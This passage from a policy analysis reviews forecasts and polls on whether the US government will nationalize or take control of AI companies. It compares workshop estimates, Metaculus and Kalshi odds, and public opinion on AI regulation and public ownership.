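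Before giving their final answers, participants saw data on 35 earlier American innovations, sorted into five groups. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of the very expensive "megaprojects" but only 23% of past advances in AI. Weighting the groups equally would imply a 59% chance that a government-led project would build the new system. Participants then raised their estimates, but stayed well below 59%. Four thought officials would prefer to let companies lead, and four thought AI might advance too fast for the government to organize a project in time. One noted that the data included no nationalizations.

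Even with a deadline of 2035, the group was much less confident than Aschenbrenner. He predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, though he defined such a project more loosely. Eleven people are a small sample, and they met before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and before anyone had seen Mythos. There is also little evidence on how accurate forecasts from such workshops are over a decade.

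Newer estimates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public questions. Its *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project before 2029. In November 2025, 82 forecasters put the chance at 20%, and on 4 June 2026, 111 put it at 23%. The Pentagon dispute and the announcement of Mythos came between those dates, but neither seems to have changed many minds. The Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 eight days after the second forecast, which may have changed since.

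On Kalshi, people bet money on whether the government will take "operational control" of an AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that tracks such markets, reported odds of 37% on 18 March, and Octagon AI (2026) reported 40% in June. Kalshi's deadline is a year later than the one on Metaculus, but if the yearly risk is constant, the extra year would raise Metaculus's 23% only to about 30%. The rest of the gap may come from the wording or from thin trading, since people had traded only 419 contracts, each paying at most a dollar. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move.

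How a question defines nationalization can change the forecast as much as any event. In Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, the estimate in October 2025 was 75% for "soft" nationalization of at least one leading company and 40% for "hard" nationalization, but only two people had answered, so the numbers are almost useless as evidence. In a similar question, Mantic's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a company counts as "hard" nationalized if the government either holds a majority of it or exercises "comprehensive control" over it, so even "hard" nationalization could happen without a change of owner. In an older question, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, the estimated chance that the group will be part of a nationalized organisation was 12% in December 2024.

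| Question | Date of estimate | Participants | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project builds the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, if this happens in the US by 2035 | 2025 | 11 | 34% |
| US government controls an AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 111 | 23% |
| US government takes operational control of one before 2030 (Kalshi) | June 2026 | 419 contracts | 40% |
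| First developer of AGI belongs to a nationalized organisation (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 69 | 12% |
| US restricts computing capacity before 2050 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 106 | 39.9% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |

Forecasts of new laws are harder to find than forecasts of takeovers, although a licensing law is more likely than a takeover. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would enact a law substantively regulating AI, or authorising such regulation, before 2026. The consensus in December 2025 was 1%. The forecasters were right, but the question was easy because only 26 days remained.

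### What the public wants

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Jobs were the most common worry, with 84% seeing AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% said it could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The share who feared losing control of AI had hardly changed since August 2025, despite the break-ins of the summer.

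A different question produced a much lower figure that month. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The other poll asked about something that could happen rather than a high risk of it, so someone who sees a small chance of disaster could say yes to that question and no to this one. In the same ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. None of these answers shows how many people would class AI with nuclear weapons, since a person can fear hacking, or even extinction, without thinking of AI as a weapon.

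Support for government power also shrinks as the question becomes more specific. The survey company Verasight (2026) polled 1,690 adults in June. Eighty-one percent would let the federal government block the release of an AI system it considered risky, but only 49% said the government, rather than technology companies, should have the final say on safety standards. Thirty percent trusted the government more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, which suggests that many people want the government to have a veto without much trusting its judgment.

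Polls also show no consensus among voters on who should regulate AI, despite their distrust of AI companies. In July 2023 a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution on AI, found that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% supported a federal agency for AI and 14% did not. But when Fox News offered voters a list of possible overseers in December 2025, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of the states (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

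The same thing happens with questions about competition. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of 1,277 adults said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults that month, found that most people also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. People want both when pollsters don't force a choice, so politicians can quote whichever answer suits them.

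Public ownership polls better than its place in American politics would suggest. Verasight found that 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and 64% still did when the question named Bernie Sanders. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more Democratic voters supported than opposed public ownership and operation of AI, but People's Policy Project campaigns for public ownership and commissioned the poll. People also support receiving a share of the profits more readily when the question leaves out the costs. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a policy group's test of 79 economic proposals in which people saw arguments on both sides, which is a better guide to how a policy would do in a campaign.

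Confidence in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2023 KPMG survey described by Axios, 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI needed regulation. In Britain 45% were confident their government could regulate it, and in the United States 49% were, compared with 86% in China.

This support has not produced a federal law so far, and Congress has not created the federal AI agency that a majority backed more than three years ago. Voters may care more about other issues, and companies have lobbied hard on AI regulation. Polls are better evidence that a new law would be popular than that Congress will pass it.

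### Whether greater fear goes with expecting more control

If belief in the danger leads to state control, as Thompson and Smith argue, people who rate the danger higher might also expect more control. None of these forecasts or polls measures that link directly. Williams and Parry and their colleagues asked about epidemics, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked about government projects. Researchers could test the link by asking the same people how likely AI is to cause mass deaths and how likely the government is to gain a power such as blocking releases. They could then ask how the second answer would change if officials came to believe in the danger.

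The workshop participants' reasons give the most support to the idea that fear leads to control. Three said that a threat from China would make a government-led project more likely. Five thought a military adversary's progress would make legal compulsion more likely, and one thought a sudden disaster would make nationalization more likely. Participants also worried that officials might overlook faster AI research because it attracts less attention than progress towards a biological or nuclear weapon would. But these comments only describe what participants thought would make a government act. They don't show that the most frightened participants gave the highest estimates.

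Among the public, worry about AI seems more closely tied to wanting government control than to expecting it. In September, CBS News found that concern about jobs was especially strong among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults in May what they thought the government would do. Two-thirds said its policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI was used appropriately, and those people were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Fear of losing jobs is different from fear of mass death, and someone who expects bad policy might still expect a government takeover of AI labs. Even so, these findings don't support the idea that people who fear AI are confident the government will step in.
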